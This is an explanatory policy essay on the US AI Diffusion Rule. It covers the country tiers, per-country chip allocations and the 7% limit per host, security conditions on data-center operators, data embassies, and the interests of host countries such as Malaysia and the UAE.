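The Diffusion Rule divided the world into three tiers and limited how much computing power could go to the middle one, but it did not require companies to build only in allied countries.

| Tier | Members | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners | Almost no restrictions |
| 2 | Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Singapore, India, Israel and Poland | Limits by buyer, company and country |
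| 3 | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

A company's nationality mattered as well as its location. A company in Japan got Tier 1 treatment only if it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in a Tier 1 country, so an Emirati company couldn't avoid the limits by opening a subsidiary in Tokyo.

A buyer in a Tier 2 country could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and those chips did not count toward the country's limit. Beyond that, each country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or just under 50,000 H100s. A government could double its allocation by signing an agreement to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial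 Intelligence* (2025).

A trusted company from a Tier 2 country could apply for much more, up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in each country by the end of 2027. The limits were meant to keep such a company's clusters about a year behind those needed for the most advanced models. They also allowed fewer chips as chips improved, since 50,000 H100s had the same TPP as about 13,200 GB300s.

Companies from Tier 1 countries could get a single authorization to build data centers in Tier 2 countries, with limits based on each company's total computing power.

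| Location | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The 18 allies and partners together | 0 | 500,000 |
| All Tier 2 countries together | 0 | 250,000 |
| Any one Tier 2 country | 0 | 70,000 |

The company could not reach all the maximums at once. If it put 250,000 chips in Tier 2 countries and kept 500,000 in the United States, it would have only 250,000 left for the allies. It would also need at least four Tier 2 countries, because three could take only 210,000. A Japanese company with a million chips faced the same limits of 250,000 across all Tier 2 countries and 70,000 in any one of them, but did not have to keep half its chips in the United States.

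To add one chip in a country where it had already reached 7%, the company would have to add about 13 elsewhere. Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor may hold 625,000 H100-equivalents. If so, Oracle would have needed nearly 9 million in total to keep that cluster within 7%. CSIS noted in 2025 that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed the limit.

Unlike a list of approved hosts, the 7% limit capped each company's losses even if Washington misjudged a host. If a Tier 2 government seized a company's chips, or a missile destroyed them, the company would lose at most 7% of its computing power. The limit gave less protection to the industry as a whole. If every American cloud company put 7% of its computing power in the same country, that country would host about 1.1 million of their combined 16 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Chinese companies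 rent.

According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), buyers in the 18 allied countries also had to promise not to rent out their chips to train the most advanced closed models for companies from outside Tier 1. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a training run like Kimi K3's, at about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, would have been below it. K3 would have been exempt at any size because Moonshot published its weights. Chinese companies could therefore have kept training strong models in Japan under this condition.

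Industry and foreign governments protested the rule, as Morrison Foerster recounts, and BIS dropped it two days before companies had to comply. Nobody knows how well its limits would have worked. The full Emirati campus would have far exceeded them, since it would hold almost 20 times the 320,000 chips allowed to one trusted Emirati company. Its first two buildings could have fit within that allowance.

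### Conditions on operators

A government can also accept a less trusted location and impose conditions on the operator. The Diffusion Rule did this as well as setting limits. CSIS counts 19 certification and policy requirements for companies that wanted the broad authorization. These companies had to vet staff, report where they installed chips, protect shipments and keep records. They also had to limit how quickly anyone could copy data from systems holding model weights.

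These conditions address particular dangers more directly than a list of allies does. Staff checks make theft harder, and regular counts of the chips would reveal large diversions. If control over logins stays in the United States, the operator can shut out customers even when the host country objects. But the conditions cannot stop the host country's army from entering the building. They also cost money, especially for a new Malaysian operator, which would have to build many systems that a large American cloud company already has.

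The best time to impose conditions is before delivery. If an operator fails an inspection, the US government can refuse to license the next 35,000 chips, but it can't easily retrieve the 35,000 already delivered. It would be sensible to match the size of each delivery to the number of chips the operator has shown it can protect.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, in which the host country gives a foreign state some of the legal protections of an embassy. Estonia set up the best-known example in Luxembourg after the two governments signed an agreement in 2017. It holds copies of important Estonian records so that the state can keep working if an attack disables its systems at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission.

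Other countries have considered using the idea commercially. Under a law Bahrain passed in 2018, data that foreign customers store in its data centers can remain subject to their home country's law. In 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies operate data centers there under foreign law, by agreement between the states.

An agreement to create an American enclave of this kind in Riyadh could settle in advance which country's courts would have jurisdiction. It could also forbid Saudi Arabia from seizing the chips or blocking a shutdown. The site still wouldn't count as American territory for export purposes, so BIS could still require a license for each shipment.

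A legal enclave's protection would depend on the host's willingness to respect it. Iran had a legal duty to protect the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, but its government supported the students who seized it. A host could also make a data center useless without entering it by cutting off electricity, cooling water or network cables. Bahrain's law did not protect Amazon's customers from Iranian drones. Legal enclaves are most useful for preventing disputes with friendly governments, which are already unlikely to seize a data center.

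### What host countries want

Host countries have reason to think that Washington treats them as sites for its industry rather than as partners. Under the Diffusion Rule, the United States would have limited how many chips they could have to keep them behind the leaders. CSIS argues that telling a country it probably can't win is very different from forbidding it to try. Poland and the Baltic states also had a grievance of their own, because they were placed in Tier 2 despite strongly supporting American security policy.

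Controls on rentals are likely to draw similar objections, particularly in Southeast Asia. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan.

The complaint is stronger in Malaysia than in the UAE. An Emirati company leads the campus in Abu Dhabi, and its owners will share in the income. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, presents AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will be large enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The UAE also accepted drawbacks, including breaking with China on AI and becoming a more prominent target for Iran.

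Malaysia provides land and electricity for many clusters that foreign companies own or rent. CSIS cites a projection that ByteDance alone would lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, about 18% of the country's expected capacity. Malaysia gets construction work, tax revenue and electricity sales, but data centers employ few people once they are running. If Washington restricts Chinese customers such as ByteDance, Malaysia could lose much of that income without having a say in the decision.

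The United States could offer such countries a guaranteed share of the computing power, help with training engineers, and advance consultation on new controls. A guaranteed share would be worth more if local institutions owned the chips, because the order of June 2026 showed how quickly Washington can cut off foreigners who use an American service. But local ownership would make it harder for the United States to shut the chips off, and keeping that ability was one of the main reasons for renting them out instead of selling them.
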